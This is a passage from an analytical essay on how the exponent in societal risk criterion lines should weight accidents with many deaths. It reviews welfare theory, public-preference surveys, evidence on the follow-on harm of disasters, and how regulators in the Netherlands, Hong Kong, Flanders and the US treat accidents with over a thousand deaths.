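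This argument reaches Keeney's conclusion without relying on fair chances. The score for the named victim is also 0.25, so Fleurbaey's theory, like Keeney's, ranks naming Ann as the victim equally with holding a lottery, unless having had a fair chance counts as part of her wellbeing. The three premises do not require a dislike of inequality either, since a regulator who simply maximises average wellbeing satisfies all of them and has no preference between the random victim and the shared fate.

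### Two replies from catastrophe aversion

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, accept Keeney's premise that society ranks risks by expected value but do not assume risk equity. They require society to follow individual preferences when risks are independent, but allow it to apply its own preferences when many people may suffer together. They also assume that the wellbeing of people already dead does not affect present choices, and that the value of a known outcome does not depend on which generation enjoys which level of wellbeing.

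The parameter ε in the resulting formula represents the attitude to shared risks. If two people each have a wellbeing of 1 if they live and 0 if they die, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth 2 − ε. When ε is positive, the second death lowers the total value more than the first, which is catastrophe aversion. A negative ε favours both people living or both dying, and at zero the formula is an ordinary sum. The table compares this formula with the other two rules. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

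| | Fair chances | Equality afterwards | Catastrophe avoidance (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Random victim | 1.41 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Separate tosses | 1.41 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Shared fate | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Bommier and Zuber's premises allow catastrophe aversion but do not require it, since they also allow a negative ε. Their formula also does not lead to a criterion line with a constant exponent. Applied to individuals, it makes each further death worse than the last by the same factor, 1/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, the hundredth death is 2.7 times as bad as the first and the thousandth about 23,000 times as bad. With N², the hundredth is 199 times as bad as the first and the thousandth 1,999 times.

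The "individuals" in their model are whole generations, and the fate they share is the end of the world. They wanted to explain why society might discount the future without valuing later generations less. An earlier explanation matched the usual discount rates only if the probability of extinction was 1 to 5 per cent a year. But a planner who was averse enough to catastrophe could discount substantially even if extinction were extremely unlikely.

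*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) questions the premise that people's risks are independent. The risks to neighbours of a chemical plant are not, because the same explosion can kill them all. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Keeney's conflict still holds if shifting risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one does not reduce the correlation between their risks. If the correlation falls, spreading the risk can make a catastrophe less likely.

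Suppose a large tank is expected to have two accidents in a million years, either of which would kill all 200 people in one neighbourhood. The operator replaces it with four small tanks in different neighbourhoods. Each small tank is expected to have one accident in a million years, which would kill 100 people.

| | One large tank | Four small tanks |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 200 | 400 |
| Each exposed person's risk per million years | 2 | 1 |
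| Largest death toll | 200 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per million years | 400 | 400 |
| Expected value of N² per million years | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The small tanks spread the risk over twice as many people and also halve the largest death toll. A regulator who wants fair chances and one who wants to avoid catastrophes would both choose them. Keeney's conflict between these two aims therefore exists for independent risks, but it need not arise when a regulator decides where to put a hazardous plant.

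### From a family to a town

The case for a shared fate is strongest when the group includes everyone whose wellbeing counts. A town is part of a larger society, and even a major accident usually leaves most of the town alive. If the depot's gas cloud kills 200 people, their relatives, colleagues and friends survive to grieve, and the victims and survivors are as unequal as if the 200 had died in separate accidents.

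The square-root version of Fleurbaey's rule shows how much the size of the society matters. If k people die in a society of n, the equally distributed equivalent falls from 1 to (1 − k/n)². The loss per death is then

(2 − k/n) / n

If a village of 1,000 is a society of its own, each death in an accident that kills everyone there counts half as much as a death in an accident that kills one person. If the same village is part of the Netherlands, each death counts only about 0.003 per cent less, so the effect almost vanishes, as it does with Bernoulli's logarithm. Equality after the event therefore gives a national regulator almost no reason to depart from α = 1 when judging an accident at one chemical plant.

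A regulator could try to restore the discount by treating the village as a separate society. A general rule of this kind would require society to follow a group's expected wellbeing whenever the group takes a risk that all its members share equally and everyone else's situation is certain. Fleurbaey proves that this rule, together with the premise about options that turn out better whatever happens, rules out any dislike of inequality. Society must then rank risks by a weighted sum of expected wellbeing, and with equal weights every death counts the same. Fleurbaey regards this as a serious challenge to the theory, but replies that it is reasonable to care whether a group that takes a risk ends up worse off than everyone else.

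Fairness between communities can be a reason against concentrating losses. Fishburn and Sarin (1991), in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, study how deaths are distributed over groups, separately from the number of deaths. An accident that kills everyone in one village treats its inhabitants equally, but the country's whole loss falls on a single community. Someone who cares about equality between communities would rather spread the same number of deaths over many villages.

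Gajdos and colleagues defend a more limited preference for dying with others. In one of their examples, two ways of evacuating five passengers give each passenger the same risk and each death toll the same probability, so neither the individual risks nor the F-N curve distinguish them. One passenger has a 1 in 4 chance of dying alone under the first plan, while two passengers each have a 1 in 8 chance under the second. A society that wants fewer people exposed to the risk of dying alone can therefore prefer the first plan. But they think it reasonable to prefer dying with others only if the number of others who die is not substantial, which would exclude most of the accidents that criterion lines are meant to control.

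If an entire society is at risk, everyone shares the same fate, and the discount in the square-root example reaches one half. Fishburn, whom Bommier and Zuber quote, took the opposite view, that spreading risk would be "appealing if the fate of the human race were at stake". Fleurbaey calls the appeal of catastrophe avoidance an "illusion" and suspects that it comes from worrying that a catastrophe could prevent later generations from existing. Fleurbaey's model has a fixed population that already includes everyone relevant, including future generations. The half-weight therefore applies only if nobody outside the group depends on its survival, which is not true of a living generation whose death would prevent all later ones.

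## Evidence on public preferences and on the wider damage of large accidents

The disagreement about the exponent is partly factual. Dutch officials chose an exponent above 1 because they believed society is averse to large disasters, so it matters whether people want regulators to give such disasters extra weight. Others would add weight only for the harm that large accidents do beyond the deaths, so it also matters whether that harm grows faster than the death toll.

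### What Underground passengers wanted

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground began to review how it set its safety spending. Over the long run, about half the deaths on its network were likely to come from accidents that kill ten or more people. If passengers dreaded those accidents more than single deaths, the company had a reason to spend more per death prevented than road planners did.

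In early 1994, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people who used both the Underground and cars whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. The participants discussed safety in 30 groups of six to eight, but each person answered the main questions alone. Of the 222 who answered, 20 per cent agreed, 13 per cent were neutral and 67 per cent disagreed (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*).

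In their review of such surveys, Rheinberger and Treich describe the 67 per cent as people who thought separate accidents worse. But someone who considers the two equally bad would also disagree with the statement. Another question distinguished these views by having respondents choose between two safety schemes with the same budget. Each scheme was expected to prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one in large accidents and the other in small ones.

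| Preferred scheme | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Prevents deaths in large accidents | 23% |
| Both equally good | 31% |
| Prevents deaths in small accidents | 46% |

People with a preference then said how many deaths a scheme for small accidents would have to prevent to be as good as the one for large accidents. On average, they valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident.

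The researchers later decided that a plain average of such ratios is misleading. Suppose half of a group values A twice as much as B, and the other half values B twice as much as A. The group is evenly divided, but the average ratios of A to B and of B to A are both 1.25. Their improved method gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other a fraction of 1, then divides one option's average score by the other's. This lowered the value for large accidents from 0.98 to 0.79.

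Each figure is an estimate of N^(α−1), so it implies a value for the exponent α. If a large Underground accident kills 27 people, the ratio of 0.98 gives α = 0.99 and the ratio of 0.79 gives α = 0.93. If the passengers had weighted accidents by the square of the number of deaths (α = 2), the ratio would have been 27.

Even so, the survey does not show that passengers thought deaths in large accidents were less bad. Some doubted that spending could prevent such accidents, since each has a unique and unpredictable cause. Passengers were asked to assume that both schemes would work equally well, but they may not have believed it.

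In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) concluded that Underground safety deserved a higher value than road safety, but only because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, not the possibility of a catastrophe. An improved averaging method reduced this premium from 51 to 16 per cent. Since 2003, British road and rail planners have used the same value for preventing a death.

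A later rail study, *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010), also found that respondents did not place a significantly higher value on preventing a death in an accident with many victims, whether they were surveyed face to face or online. They cared more about who was at fault, and valued preventing a death caused by a failure of the railway above preventing one caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

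### Asking people to trade accidents

French officials gave very different answers. Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, questioned 23 people who made decisions about industrial risk around Lyon. The officials stated what probability of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten deaths. That probability depends on the exponent applied to the number of deaths.

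| Exponent (α) | Equally bad probability of 100 deaths | Equally bad probability of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The officials were strongly averse to catastrophes, so their answers lay below the first row. The sample was tiny, but it included most of the people who made such decisions in the area. Hubert and colleagues took the result as support for giving large accidents extra weight.

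Answers to questions of this kind also depend on how people perceive small probabilities. *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, the Delft thesis on flood standards, tested this and reports that participants treated all probabilities below 1 in 100 as largely the same. Suppose an official counts every death equally but reacts to a chance of 1 in 10,000 as if it were 1 in 1,000. For 1,000 deaths, this official would answer 1 in 10,000, which looks like an exponent of 1.5 even though the official gives large accidents no extra weight.

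Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the probabilities fixed and letting people adjust the number of deaths. In a simple version, a respondent compares two emergency plans, each with two equally likely outcomes. Under plan A, either nobody dies or 200 people die. Under plan B, either x people die or 100 die. The respondent chooses the x that makes the plans equally bad. The interviewer then replaces "nobody" in plan A with that number and asks for a new x. The respondent judges each new number of deaths to be worse than the last by the same amount, which is how much worse 200 deaths are than 100.

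| Exponent (α) | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 76 | 172 | 279 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 173 | 245 | 300 |

Each further death matters more to the respondent than the one before if the gaps between answers shrink, as in the bottom row, and less if they grow.

Abrahamsson and Tehler (2006), in *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, used a method of this type with 87 people in Sweden who had worked in or studied risk and crisis management. For death tolls between zero and 1,000, most gave answers like those in the top row, with growing gaps, meaning that they preferred to risk a large loss of life for a chance of a small one.

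Swiss regulators use lines with α = 2, but Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found no extra aversion to accidents with many deaths among lay people or hazard experts. In one of two tasks, both with between one and 100 possible deaths, participants chose between road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. Their choices fitted an exponent of 0.84.

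At that exponent, an accident with six deaths is as bad as 4.5 single deaths, and one with 1,000 deaths would be as bad as 331. But the road choices involved only one to six deaths a year, so they are poor evidence about an explosion that kills a thousand, though they are good evidence that people do not weight small road death tolls by the square of the number killed.

The type of hazard may explain some of the disagreement. Rheinberger and Treich describe a survey by Itaoka and colleagues, who asked people what they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity. Respondents were averse to catastrophes when asked about nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, but they concentrated on the number of deaths and neglected the probability. Their answers are evidence that people fear nuclear disasters, but an exponent describes how people trade deaths against frequency, and they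 cannot make that trade if they neglect frequency.

### How the wording changes the answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 how easily such preferences can reverse. They asked people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One programme would certainly leave 400 dead and 200 alive. The other had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would.

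Both programmes have 400 expected deaths, so a person who weights every death equally is indifferent between them. A person who squares the number of deaths prefers the certain loss, which scores 160,000, to the gamble, which has an expected score of 240,000. James Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 and added a version that mentioned both the deaths and the survivors.

| Wording | Chose the certain loss, 1981 | Chose the certain loss, 2001 |
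|---|---|---|
| People saved | 72% | 68% |
| People who die | 22% | 23% |
| Both | not asked | 43% |

A regulator could therefore find support for an exponent above or below 1 by changing a few words. Safety surveys usually describe outcomes as deaths, which makes people more willing to gamble. Baruch Fischhoff used this wording in 1983, varying the toll from 100 to 100,000 deaths and also varying the probability. In each case, at least 70 per cent of respondents chose the gamble.

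These questions also pose a choice that regulators of rare accidents seldom face. Choosing the certain loss means that 400 people will die, whereas the alternative leaves a chance that everyone lives. Many people dislike choosing certain deaths, whatever they think of large accidents. At the hypothetical depot, an operator who replaces the risk of one rare accident with the risk of several less deadly ones may still find that none of them happens.

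A preference for treating people equally can also look like a preference for catastrophe. In an experiment, Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked participants how to divide a scarce serum among 100 hypothetical islanders. If everyone gets the same dose, each islander has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If the 50 northerners get all of it, each northerner has a 5 per cent chance and each southerner a 15 per cent chance. Expected deaths are ten in both cases, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

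Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because equal doses produce a slightly wider spread of possible death tolls. The difference is minute, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 if the northerners get everything. Participants' judgments of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. They were choosing fair chances, so their choices do not determine what the exponent should be.

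Small surveys can give conflicting results even when the question is nearly the same. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked 118 people to choose between one certain death and 100 independent risks, and 100 preferred the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 out of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara showed participants different patterns of death tolls before asking about the disease, and the patterns influenced the participants' choices. They suggest that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. If so, a survey held just after a major disaster would measure a different exponent from one held in a year without one.

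Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results, of which 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, three point towards avoiding them and three are mixed. This count overstates the case against extra weight because it includes the islanders and the Underground passengers, whose average valuation was originally close to neutral. The comparisons of transport accidents, in which people gave no extra weight to size, are more relevant. They support an exponent of about 0.8 to 1 for road and railway accidents with far fewer than 1,000 deaths.

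All these surveys are hypothetical, so careless answers have no consequences. Experiments with money avoid that weakness but have others. Participants in one study paid more to insure against losses that struck them separately than against losses that struck everyone together, which suggests that they minded a shared loss less. Other experiments on shared gains and losses have given conflicting results.

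Manfred Milinski and colleagues simulated a financial catastrophe in a 2008 experiment. Groups of six players, each with €40, had to contribute at least €120 in total over ten rounds or face a 90 per cent chance of losing all the money they had left. Only five of ten groups raised enough. A player who contributed €20 in a successful group kept €20 for certain, while a player in a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep only €4 on average. Even someone with no aversion to catastrophe therefore had good reason to want the group to succeed, so the game mainly tested whether people could cooperate.

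### Officials and the public

British Rail, like the Lyon officials, favoured extra weight. In 1994 it adopted two values for preventing a death. It used the road value of £715,330 for accidents over which passengers or workers had substantial control, such as single deaths on platforms. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where a danger affected many people who had little or no control over it, or where the existing risk was high. It based the higher figure on the judgement of experienced decision-makers, who considered the potential for catastrophe together with dread, blame, lack of control and other factors.

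If the experts' premium had been entirely for size, and a typical large accident killed 27 people, the premium would imply an exponent of 1.3. Other factors contributed to the premium, so the exponent for size alone must have been lower. Passengers surveyed in the same year placed no premium on size.

The trained Swedes and Rheinberger's hazard experts were not averse to large accidents either, so expertise does not explain the gap. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues compared the Swedish public with public administrators in 2012. Members of the public preferred preventing frequent traffic accidents with single deaths to preventing rare ones with many. Among the administrators, about 40 per cent favoured each option and 20 per cent had no preference.

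Responsibility for a particular place may matter more than knowledge. Rheinberger and Treich warn that the Lyon officials, who were in charge of local safety, may have considered constraints that the survey did not mention. An official can expect an inquiry after an explosion that kills 100 people, but probably not after 100 separate road deaths.

In follow-up questions, Rheinberger's participants instead held planners accountable for many small accidents and excused rare large ones as random events. This may be one reason they concentrated on frequency.

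How regulators should use the officials' answers depends on why the officials gave them. If the officials know from experience how badly a disaster would disrupt Lyon, regulators should include that disruption when they estimate the damage. If the officials fear for their own positions, the public has no reason to pay for their aversion. Hubert and colleagues measured how averse the officials were, but either reason could produce the same answers.

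### When each further death seems to matter less

Psychologists offer a further explanation for exponents below 1. According to Weber's law, the stronger a sensation already is, the larger a change must be for people to notice it. A candle, for example, makes a visible difference in a dark room but almost none in a bright one. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues applied this idea to saving lives in 1997. They found that as the number of people at risk grew, people became largely insensitive to how many lives an intervention would save, an effect they called psychophysical numbing.

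The experiment shows that people respond to proportions. An aid programme that saves 1,000 people from a danger threatening 2,000 seems more impressive than one that saves 1,000 out of 100,000, though both save the same number. The experiment does not quite measure α, because researchers must vary the number of deaths to measure an exponent.

The two effects may have the same cause. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that numbing could make an accident with 1,000 deaths seem less than ten times as bad as one with 100, which would put α below 1. They mention three possible reasons: people cannot feel the difference between large numbers, they care more about identified victims than statistical ones, and they lose motivation when they think of those they cannot save. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues argued in 2015 that this last effect could even make the perceived value of saving one more person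 negative.

Few people would defend that conclusion if it were spelled out. The main principle that could justify a declining weight, equality between victims and survivors, doesn't explain the size of the effect either. In a country the size of the Netherlands, that principle reduces the weight of a death in a 1,000-death accident by only about 0.003 per cent, whereas α = 0.84 reduces the average weight by two thirds.

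The Delft thesis gives another reason to suspect that numbing is a habit of perception. Its participants became less sensitive to each additional unit of loss as flood losses grew. The effect was stronger for large gains, and their answers to ordinary economic questions followed a similar pattern. People who respond to money this way have not necessarily decided that later victims matter less. Together with the reversals caused by wording, this makes numbing look much more like a failure of imagination than a considered value.

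The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries that the same failure affects policy on global dangers. He compares a one in a million chance of losing 200 million people with the certain loss of 200. The expected deaths are practically identical, but Sunstein thinks losing 200 million people, two thirds of the population of the United States, would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He fears that governments would nevertheless give the one in a million risk the lowest priority.

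Researchers could test which interpretation is right by letting people reconsider their answers. They would ask a large representative sample and a separate sample of officials to compare rare accidents of the same type, with pictures to explain the probabilities. Half the participants would read about deaths and half about survivors. The questions would state that the wider damage per death is the same, so that participants don't include their own assumptions about it.

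Participants would then see what their answers imply. Someone who favours preventing large accidents might learn that this choice leads to 45 more deaths a century on average, as in the example of the level crossings and the chlorine tank. Someone who gives less weight to each additional victim would see the 1,000 victims of a disaster described as ten groups of 100. If participants kept their preferences after seeing this, there would be good reason to treat those preferences as values.

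### What happened after five disasters

Even if people want no extra weight for size itself, a regulator should spend more per death on preventing large accidents if they cause more other harm per death. Suppose the follow-on harm is r times the harm of the deaths themselves, and an accident with one death has none. The earlier formula for matching an exponent to the damage from a 1,000-death accident then becomes, for any death toll,

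α = 1 + log(1 + r) / log N

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody died as a direct result, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. The accident scores zero on any measure that raises the number of deaths to a positive exponent.

For the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, the estimate of α depends on which deaths are counted. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, while local authorities have linked about 2,300 to the hardships of evacuation and displacement. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of decommissioning, decontamination and compensation at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. At $7 million per death, this cost is about 12 times the value of the 2,300 deaths, which gives α = 1.3. But if the evacuation deaths are counted as follow-on harm, the accident itself killed one person, and α can't be estimated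 because an accident with one death has the same weight at every exponent.

People's reactions to the Fukushima accident also added to the damage. Researchers found that residents near a nuclear power station in China afterwards considered an accident much more likely and the risk much less acceptable. Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations. An analyst has to judge how much of the cost of such decisions to attribute to the accident and how much to the governments that made them.

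In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas that injured more than 500,000 people. The state government confirmed about 3,800 deaths, though other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide, the American parent company, settled for $470 million, which is a poor measure of the harm because it comes to less than $1,000 for each person killed or injured.

British transport values give a better idea of how injuries compare with deaths. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that planners value preventing a serious injury at roughly 10 per cent of the value of preventing a death, and a slight injury at about 1 per cent. If all the Bhopal injuries were slight, they would be as bad as 5,000 deaths, and α would be 1.1. If all were serious, they would be as bad as 50,000 deaths, and α would be 1.3.

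The attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate, but the public's reaction shows how fear can cause further deaths. Many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon later put the total as high as 2,300. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people, so these estimates add roughly a half to three quarters to the death toll.

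The Hatfield rail crash also led passengers to switch to the roads, where perhaps five people died as a result, compared with four in the crash itself.

| Disaster | Deaths counted (N) | Follow-on harm included | Ratio to the harm of the deaths (r) | Matching α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0 | Clean-up | none | none |
| Hatfield | 4 | Extra road deaths | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Fukushima | 2,300 | Clean-up and compensation | 12 | 1.3 |
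| September 2001 | 3,000 | Extra road deaths | 0.5–0.8 | 1.05–1.07 |
| Bhopal | 3,800 | Injuries | 1.3–13 | 1.1–1.3 |

On these estimates, the shift to the roads killed more people per original victim after Hatfield than after the September 11 attacks, although the attacks had about 750 times as many victims. The two cases show that follow-on harm per death can fall as the death toll rises, but they cannot establish a trend, and the Hatfield figure is little more than a guess.

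Each exponent in the table reflects only one or two kinds of damage, not total harm. A full account of the September attacks would have to include destroyed buildings, lost business and possibly two wars. On the other hand, these disasters are famous partly because of their consequences, so someone who looked only at famous accidents would overestimate the follow-on harm of large accidents in general.

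The assumption that single deaths have no follow-on harm also raises the exponents. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, property damage was almost a third of the estimated cost of British road accidents in 2010, and the true share may have been higher because people report so little of it. If every single-death accident caused follow-on harm half as bad as the death, the lower estimate for September 2001 would give α = 1, because the harm per death would be the same in the attacks as in single-death accidents.

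### Fitting an exponent to damage

Nobody in the debate over criterion lines seems to have fitted total damage to deaths across a broad sample of accidents. Doing so would require a list of physical events, such as derailments, gas releases and dam failures, whether or not they killed anyone or made the news. For each event, economists would add up deaths, injuries, clean-up, lost production and the costs of public reactions over perhaps ten years, then fit

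log T = a + α log N

where T is the total harm, including the deaths, and a is a constant. The slope would be the exponent. They would have to estimate it separately for each industry, since the same number of deaths may cause far more disruption at a reactor than on a road, and analyse accidents without deaths on their own because zero has no logarithm.

The spread around the fitted line would matter as much as its slope. If accidents with the same death toll often differed tenfold in total harm, even the best exponent would predict it badly, and regulators would do better to estimate harm case by case. The fit would also be least certain for the largest accidents, because so few industrial accidents have killed more than 1,000 people. At 1,000 deaths, an exponent of 1.4 gives an estimate of harm about eight times as large as an exponent of 1.1 does.

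## Why the lines stop at about a thousand deaths

Accidents that kill more than 1,000 people are rare, but some chemical plants and dams could cause one, so a regulator who draws a criterion line has to decide how to treat them. Some regulators forbid accidents above a set death toll. Others set a frequency floor and do not require any accident to be rarer than that, however many people it would kill. Some send the largest cases to a special review, and some set no criterion for them.

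The Dutch formula for chemical installations, 10⁻³/N², has no upper limit on N, the number of deaths, but the 2004 decree defined societal risk as the yearly chances that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die. An accident with 100,000 deaths therefore counts towards the chance of "at least 1,000" exactly as an accident with 1,000 does. The formula would require the larger accident to be 10,000 times rarer, but the definition did not require anyone to check this.

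### Hong Kong's vertical line

Hong Kong's first risk guidelines for hazardous installations, from 1990, allowed accidents with 1,000 deaths no more than once in a billion years. As Hung and Lee (2020) explain in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, the government kept this limit in the 1993 guidelines, which still apply. These have an upper and a lower line, with an ALARP region between them. The upper line is 10⁻³/N, which would allow accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in a million years, but at 1,000 deaths it drops vertically to once in a billion years, making the limit 1,000 times stricter.

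At that point the limit equals the Dutch one, although at 100 deaths it is 100 times more lenient. The government made large accidents a special case because Hong Kong is so crowded. Only about a quarter of the land is built up, and that part holds roughly 27,500 people per square kilometre. At that density, about 86,000 people would live within a kilometre of a plant, which is the farthest that the city controls development around existing sites. An accident that killed just over 1 per cent of them would reach the vertical line.

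Hung and Lee, who work for the city's Environmental Protection Department, say the vertical line is particularly important for keeping hazardous installations away from populated areas and new housing away from the installations. They report that the number of people exposed to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000 fell from about 83,000 in 1987 to 1,500 in 1995 and zero in 2000. These figures measure individual risk, for which Hong Kong has a separate limit, so they do not show how much the vertical line contributed. The government also moved oil and explosives depots and installed equipment at waterworks to absorb leaking chlorine. It moved one explosives depot from an island near the city to caverns in a bay with no land access, both for safety and to free the old site for development.

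Engineers who adapted the guidelines to landslides in the late 1990s found the vertical line very stringent. The government cannot move a hillside above a housing estate as it can an explosives depot. The engineers' preferred chart has a region of "intense scrutiny" for accidents with more than 1,000 deaths.

A dispute over an aviation fuel depot tested when analysts could dismiss unlikely accidents. In 2002 the government approved the depot after a study that identified the sudden loss of a tank's entire contents but did not calculate its risk, because the analysts thought it extremely unlikely. The owner of a nearby steel mill, where burning fuel could have killed workers, challenged the approval in court. Two courts rejected the challenge, but in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the permit.

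Since then, analysts in Hong Kong have had to assess every accident with a frequency above once in a billion years. They may leave out rarer ones, but must consider their combined frequency if there are several. For example, if each of 20 tanks could cause a 1,000-death accident 0.2 times in a billion years, each accident alone would be rare enough to leave out, but their combined frequency would be four in a billion years, which exceeds the limit. Hong Kong's ban on accidents with 1,000 or more deaths therefore applies only above a very low frequency.

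### Flanders: no probability is low enough

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has a stricter rule for its largest chemical sites. Its criterion starts at ten deaths and ends at 1,000, according to *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a Danish review from 2009. Scheres and Mentink (2024) point out that any chance of 1,000 or more deaths exceeds the criterion, in *Gebiedsgericht beoordelingskader Seveso* ("Area-based assessment framework for Seveso"), a report for the Flemish government. The European rules for such sites are named after Seveso, an Italian town that had a chemical accident in 1976.

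Suppose the hypothetical depot were in Flanders and the town had grown until the gas cloud could kill 1,010 people. Even if the operator installed valves and alarms that made the cloud a million times rarer, the depot would still fail the Flemish criterion. To pass, it would have to store less gas or have fewer people nearby. Critics object that the criterion gives companies no credit for preventing an accident, as opposed to limiting its consequences. They also find it illogical to judge smaller accidents by their probability and the largest by their consequences alone.

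The result can also depend on who counts as a member of the public. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix (2022), in *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source*, describe agreements between a hazardous site and its neighbours to exchange safety information. Analysts leave the employees of neighbours who sign out of the societal risk calculation. If 50 of the 1,010 possible victims worked at a factory that signed such an agreement, the calculated toll would fall to 960. The accident would then be allowed if its probability were low enough, although the same people would still be in danger. Scheres and Mentink add that the consultants who calculate the risk have considerable freedom to decide whom to count.

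A limit at a fixed death toll also favours whoever builds first. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix, officials in the Flemish environment department, compare the Flemish approach to filling a bucket. Each new development near a plant adds to its societal risk, and nobody objects until the bucket is full. The authorities may then refuse a small project even though they approved earlier ones that added far more risk. Flanders has no ALARP region to show planners that a site is approaching the limit.

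The official code describes the criterion as a guide, but *Risk based zoning and controls on Domino-effects* (Schaerlaekens, 2025) says authorities often use it "as pass or fail". Scheres and Mentink recommended treating it as a guide again and dropping the limit of 1,000 deaths. They proposed zones based on individual risk for new buildings near a plant, with more justification for schools, hospitals and places where more than 1,000 people gather. As of October 2025, Flemish officials planned to introduce such zones in July 2026.

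### Rescher's three rules

A defence of the Flemish limit comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1983 book *Risk*. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, applies three of Rescher's rules in order of priority:

1. Dismiss extremely remote possibilities.
2. Avoid catastrophes.
3. Minimise expected deaths.

A planner who follows these criteria considers expected deaths only after ruling out every realistic catastrophe. Schaerlaekens argues that realistic accidents with more than 1,000 deaths are catastrophes that good planning can avoid, so it makes sense to forbid them.

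The order matters a great deal. Suppose a planner can put a depot on either of two sites, each with one possible accident.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,200 | 800 |
| Frequency | once in 100 million years | once in 10,000 years |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.000012 | 0.08 |

If the planner treats a once-in-100-million-years accident as realistic and a catastrophe starts at 1,000 deaths, the planner must choose site B, which has more than 6,000 times as many expected deaths as site A. If the planner dismisses anything that rare, site A appears to have no risk and is clearly better. Site B would fail the Dutch, British and Hong Kong lines, so a regulator who adopted these rules would still need a sloping line for accidents just below the catastrophe threshold.

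The rules explain why a regulator might combine probabilities with a maximum death toll, but they do not justify ignoring prevention, because an accident that a safety system makes unrealistic should fall under the first rule. Schaerlaekens accepts that remote possibilities need separate treatment, but would remove them before calculating the F-N curve and tell the public which scenarios the analysts had included. This would give some credit for prevention, but the result would depend on which scenarios the analysts chose, and Schaerlaekens concedes that real possibilities are not easy to separate from unrealistic ones.

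French authorities already take prevention into account when they map the areas around a plant where building is restricted. According to *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, they can leave out a scenario in the lowest frequency class if it also meets requirements for passive protection or has a minimum number of guaranteed safety barriers. This gives companies a reason to install the barriers. The authorities keep the scenario in their emergency plans, so rescuers still prepare for the barriers to fail.

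### Dams above large cities

Dam regulators often cannot forbid dams whose failure could kill more than 1,000 people, because large populations already live downstream. Emptying the reservoir would remove the danger, but also the water supply, electricity and flood protection that the dam provides.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) therefore sends such cases to a special review. The chart in its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) has the same upper line as Hong Kong's, 10⁻³/N, and runs to 10,000 deaths. It counts only incremental deaths, those that the dam's failure would add to any caused by the flood itself. If a failure could cause at least 1,000 such deaths but would happen less than once in a million years, officials weigh the dam's benefits against its risks, examine how reliable the estimates are, and expect the dam to comply fully with engineering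 guidelines. More frequent failures with that many deaths are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. The US Army Corps of Engineers included a similar region in its 2014 dam safety regulation.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do significant harm, uses a frequency floor instead. The chart in its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) sets the guideline at once in 10,000 years for failures that would kill up to ten people. From ten to 1,000 deaths, the guideline is 10⁻³/N a year, where N is the number of deaths, and above 1,000 it stays at once in a million years. An earlier version of the chart had a separate box for rare failures with very many deaths, for which engineers had to consider whether further improvements were reasonably practicable. The bureau removed the box in 2022 because it now applies that test to every dam.

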